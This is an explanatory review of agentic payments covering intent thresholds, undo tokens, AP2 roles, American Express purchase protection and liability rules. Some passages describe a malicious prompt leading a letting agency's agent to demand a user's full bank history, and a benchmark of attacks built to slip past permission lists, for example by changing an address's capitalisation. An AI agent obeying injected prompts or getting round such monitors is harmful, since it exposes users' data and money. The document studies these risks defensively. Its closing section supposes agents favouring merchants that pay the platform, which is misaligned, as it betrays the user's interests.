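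Bhatia and Neuman want to base the threshold mainly on reversibility because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. They discuss a review of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues that makes reversibility one of three factors in an action's risk. The formula supports using more than reversibility. The $3 spent on a sandwich is as hard to get back as a $500 deposit, but it isn't worth asking the user about. Consumers also seem to care about the amount at stake. In an American Express survey, 52% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent buying cheap everyday items and 15% with it buying expensive ones such as electronics, even though a shop will usually take back a television more readily than opened groceries.

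Designers can tune the threshold only against users' complaints and acceptance, but Bhatia and Neuman think these measure complacency. Suppose users keep 95 of 100 purchases that were each scored as 70% likely to match their intent. The score may be too pessimistic, or users may have kept 25 unwanted purchases because returning them wasn't worth the trouble. Bhatia and Neuman call this the "calibration paradox" and don't claim to have solved it.

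They also warn against setting the threshold too high. A low threshold lets through wrong actions, which somebody will probably notice, while a high one makes the agent constantly stop and ask. Frequent questions look safer, but they teach people to approve without reading, as research on browser security warnings suggests. Anthropic's study is consistent with this, since its paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The formula assumes that the user's answer is always right. If the user approves everything, a question still costs $2 but doesn't prevent any wrong actions.

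### Passing a score to another company

Suppose a user's assistant gives a letting agency's agent a job and a signed permission to do it, along with a score of 90% for how well the job matches the user's wishes. The agency can verify the permission by checking the signature, but it doesn't receive the evidence behind the score, which includes the user's conversation with the assistant.

The agency's agent could simply trust the score. It could try to make its own estimate, but this may be impossible without the conversation. It could also ask for the conversation, but that would expose the user's private messages to another company. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score on its own is worse than no score if the recipient simply trusts it, because without a score it is at least clear that the agent has to judge for itself.

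They add that the two companies work under different norms. *Contextual integrity* is a theory of privacy that judges each flow of information by the norms of its setting, and they extend it from data to judgements about data. The assistant may be 90% sure that its user wants to send pay slips to rent an apartment, but the agency can't infer from that whether the user would accept a credit check by one of the agency's partners.

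Bhatia and Neuman therefore propose that the sender either attach a cryptographic summary of the evidence or drop the score. They don't know whether a summary can protect the conversation and still mean anything to the recipient, and they conjecture that doing both may be impossible between companies.

*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a simpler approach from payment companies. EMVCo's planned framework would share the customer's instructions without any score. A bank that can read "a racket for under $300" could judge for itself whether a basket of tennis balls fits. But it would see only what the customer approved in writing, so it might miss details from the earlier conversation, such as that the racket was for a child.

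### When a correct block harms the user

In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an assistant agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit, which takes the apartment off the market, but the user loses the money if the application isn't completed. The assistant then hands the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification because of an outdated permission or a malicious prompt. A monitor outside the model detects that this demand exceeds the assistant's permission and stops the whole process.

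The monitor applied its rules correctly, and its log will record a success. The user has lost the deposit, has no apartment and receives a generic error message. Someone handling their own application could have argued with the agency or decided that the apartment was worth handing over the bank history, but the monitor never offered the user that choice.

#### Putting the remedy in the permission

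Bhatia and Neuman's remedy builds on *sagas*, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a process with an action to undo it. For example, if an agent reserves a storage unit and then can't book a van, the software cancels the reservation.

Existing agent systems keep these undo actions in the plan for the whole job. The letting agency's agent receives only a token with its permissions, not the plan, so Bhatia and Neuman want to put the undo action in the token. A token that lets an agent hold $800 of the user's budget would also contain the authority and instructions to release it. They point out that the main token formats, such as Macaroons, don't record what to do if someone withdraws the permission after the agent has acted.

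This creates practical and legal problems. Macaroons are useful partly because a recipient can check them offline, but an offline recipient can't learn that the user's assistant has cancelled the job. Repeating a failed step is also risky, because the model may write a slightly different request the second time and the receiving system may treat it as new. If the agency's agent causes the failure but the user's assistant issued the token, it isn't clear which company is legally required to carry out the remedy.

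No undo action can recover the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that in such cases, before the system stops the process, it should tell the user which steps are completed, undone, pending or irreversible, and let the user choose which loss to accept. A security log doesn't serve this purpose, because it helps an investigator months later but not a user with a few minutes to decide. Even with the right information, a user who is asleep can't choose in time.

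A dishonest agency could exploit this choice by demanding the bank history only after the deposit, when the user could lose money by refusing. Bhatia and Neuman's own threshold rule suggests asking earlier. The deposit is the irreversible step, so the agent should check with the user before paying it, preferably showing them the agency's full list of required documents.

If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may also lower the intent threshold to avoid annoying users, which lets the agent guess more often. Bhatia and Neuman propose discouraging this by recording every recovery, even a successful one, against the reputation of the agent that made the mistake, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses. They present the risk of lower thresholds as a hypothesis and haven't measured it. They also note that researchers still dispute whether safety measures such as seat belts make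 people more careless.

### SentinelAgent's combined result

Patil tested SentinelAgent's intent check and fixed lists, separately and together, on a self-built benchmark of 516 scenarios. None of the combinations below blocked any harmless requests:

| Checks in use | Attacks stopped, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Intent check, without special training | 20 |
| List of permitted calls | 130 |
| List of permitted outputs | 20 |
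| Both lists | 150 |
| Both lists and the intent check | 150 |

Because the two lists stop every attack in the benchmark, it can't show whether adding an intent estimate makes fixed rules safer. The intent check stopped 20 attacks before the agent received any authority, and Patil describes its value as efficiency. The benchmark doesn't test human approval.

The numbers also depend on which attacks Patil chose to write. In 130 of them, the agent makes a call that the list forbids, and in the other 20 it returns a forbidden type of output. Patil calculates that the true detection rate is probably between 97.5% and 100%, but this range applies only to attacks of these types.

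He ran other tests to address this. One used 45 attacks designed to get around the lists, for example by changing the capitalisation of an address or renaming a forbidden output. In another, a language model wrote the requests as the test ran. SentinelAgent stopped every attack in both. This is reasonable evidence that the lists are hard to bypass, but they don't stop an agent from misusing a permitted call. Patil acknowledges that a benchmark built by outside attackers would be stronger evidence.

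### Twenty mistakes in a thousand purchases

A made-up example shows what each part of a combined system could contribute. Assume that:

- An agent makes 1,000 purchases, each under a signed limit of $300.
- It never exceeds a limit, but 2% of the time it buys something the user didn't want.

The result is 20 mistakes, all with valid signatures. The most the user can spend on them is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \$300 = \$6{,}000$$

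The limit caps the price of each mistaken purchase but not how many the agent makes. If dishonest merchants steered every purchase, the agent could misspend up to $300,000, unless the user had also set a total budget. The loss could be smaller than the amount spent, because shops accept returns, or larger, if the wrong spare part stops a factory.

To see what an intent check and human review would change, add some more assumptions:

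- Of the 1,000 purchases, 200 cost $250 and 800 cost $50, with the same 2% error rate for both.
- The intent check flags 75% of the wrong purchases and 5% of the right ones.
- When the agent asks about a wrong purchase, the user notices the mistake either every time or half the time.

The agent now makes four expensive mistakes and 16 cheap ones, which cost $1,800 in total. The table shows how much mistakes would still cost the user, on average, under different rules for when the agent should ask.

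| When the agent asks | Questions | User notices every mistake | User notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| When the check flags a $250 purchase | 13 | $1,050 | $1,425 |
| When the check flags any purchase | 64 | $450 | $1,125 |
| Before every $250 purchase | 200 | $800 | $1,300 |
| Before every purchase | 1,000 | $0 | $900 |

The intent check is useful here even though about three-quarters of its alarms are false. With an attentive user, asking about every flagged purchase takes 64 questions and saves $1,350, or about $21 per question. Asking about every $250 purchase saves $5 per question, and asking about everything saves $1.80 per question. If each question takes $2 worth of the user's time, asking about everything costs more than it saves.

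Users probably become less attentive as they are asked more questions, and this can change which rule is best. A user who answers 13 questions carefully still spends $1,050 on mistakes, while one who answers 64 questions and notices half of the mistakes spends $1,125. If the user were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about $1,555 would be spent on mistakes even with a question before every purchase, although those testers were approving computer commands, not purchases.

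The assumption most likely to fail is that the intent check is equally good at catching every kind of mistake. If a merchant's false claim leads the agent to make a mistake, the same claim might cause the check to miss it, and more of the 20 mistakes would then go unflagged.

### Who pays for the remaining mistakes

Unless the user checks every purchase perfectly, the agent will still spend some money on the wrong things. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. Every payment is within the agent's authority, and every merchant supplies what the agent ordered.

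Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who founded Integria AI, sums up the problem: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The problem is easier to avoid when a person approves each purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, still requires this approval, similar to Mastercard's immediate mode. Wagman expects the requirement to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

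#### The duties that AP2 assigns

AP2 divides responsibility for checking a purchase among several roles, but it doesn't allocate losses. The merchant is responsible for its prices and stock and for checking the basket against the user's limits. The credential provider checks whether the agent may use the card, and the payment processor checks that the card credential is for this basket. The provider of the approval screen has to obtain the user's informed consent. One company may play several roles, and any company can delegate its duties to another.

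In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash of the basket, confirms that it matches the payment and checks that each receipt belongs to its mandate. This can reveal whether somebody failed to do a required check. For example, the records would show if a merchant accepted a basket that broke the user's limits. But the evidence may be in different places. The credential provider has the payment half and would need to get the basket from the merchant or the shopping agent. AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request it.

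All these checks could succeed for the holiday. The shopping agent chooses the flights and the hotel, but AP2 doesn't require any role to check whether it chose well. The investigator could establish what happened and still not know who should pay for it.

#### American Express' purchase protection

American Express has offered to pay for some of these errors. Its Intent Intelligence framework, published on 13 October 2026, creates a record that could support claims for them. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes how it works. Software records the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer confirms their identity and approves the record. The system then creates an identifier and a token that represents the main limits. The agent uses the token to get a payment credential that works only within those limits,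 and pays with that credential instead of the real card number.

According to The Paypers, the main difference from current systems is that the card issuer receives the customer's instructions before the agent makes a purchase. In AP2, the credential provider receives the user's limits together with a finished purchase.

etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that the framework can also express conditions, such as buying travel insurance only after the agent has booked the flights. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) describes an American Express executive's example, in which a customer asks for white Nike trainers in size 9 and the system should block the order if the agent sends it to Adidas by mistake. This case is easy because software can compare the names of two shops. The framework had no live integrations when American Express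 published it, so nobody has yet shown how well it handles real orders.

American Express announced its Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, and *The next generation of commerce* sets out the initial terms. The protection is for US credit cards and will start "in the future". The agent must be on the company's register and must have sent it the instructions that the customer approved. If the purchase differs from those instructions and the customer has first tried to return it where possible, American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error caused directly.

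Claims may fail if the instructions are "subjective or non-verifiable", and the company's examples are the words "best" and "really nice". The protection therefore mostly covers departures from what the customer specified, and it may not cover bad judgement about what they left open:

| Approved instruction | What the agent buys | Likely result of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| An adult racket under $300 | A child's racket for $60 | American Express could pay, because the racket differs from the instruction |
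| A racket under $300 | A $279 racket when a $239 one would do | Probably no payment, because the racket fits the instruction |
| The best racket under $300 | A poor racket for $250 | American Express may refuse, because "best" is subjective |

Reviewing claims can catch mistakes that automatic checks miss. In the example of the child's racket, Mastercard's specification doesn't require software to compare the racket with the word "adult", but a person handling a claim could easily do so.

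Laurence Booth, chief executive of Trust Payments, told ABC Money that intent becomes much more subjective when a shopper asks for "the best" option or "good value". He also said that UK rules on payments and disputes mostly assume that a person makes and authorises the purchase.

Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, says the company "is not redefining the underlying liability model", as quoted by Musat in The Paypers. Customers keep their ordinary right to dispute a charge, and American Express voluntarily pays for some extra errors. It can change the terms, or suspend or limit purchases by agents, at any time. That power could help with the carelessness that worries Bhatia and Neuman, because developers would have a reason to avoid errors if too many led American Express to restrict their agents' purchases.

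#### Deciding the rules in advance

Wagman wants the industry to settle who pays before disputes arise. The loss from the holiday could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the airline whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider. She suggests asking which of them could have prevented the harm with the least effort. If the user typed the right dates, the agent's provider could easily have compared them with the flight. If the user wrote "some weekend in June", the user could more easily have prevented the harm by being more precise.

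Card companies took a similar approach when chip cards arrived, making whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave everyone a reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents might charge the loss to a merchant that skipped the mandate check. The rule would also need to cover errors of judgement, which can cause losses even when everyone does their checks, as in the holiday example. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the standards will agree on a rule, since each would prefer somebody else to pay.

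Users could prevent some losses by approving better instructions. One of Wagman's examples is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which applies Bhatia and Neuman's principle about irreversible actions without needing an intent score. Software could enforce this rule if the airline marked each fare as refundable or not. The agent would then have had to ask before booking the flights for the wrong weekend.

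Better instructions wouldn't reveal whether an agent favours someone else's interests. OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman points out that a platform could later earn fees or advertising money from merchants. Its agent might then choose a hotel that pays the platform over a better one at the same price, and either booking would satisfy the user's mandate. She wants platforms to disclose such payments and meet enforceable standards for whose interests their agents serve, as financial regulators already require of brokers and advisers.
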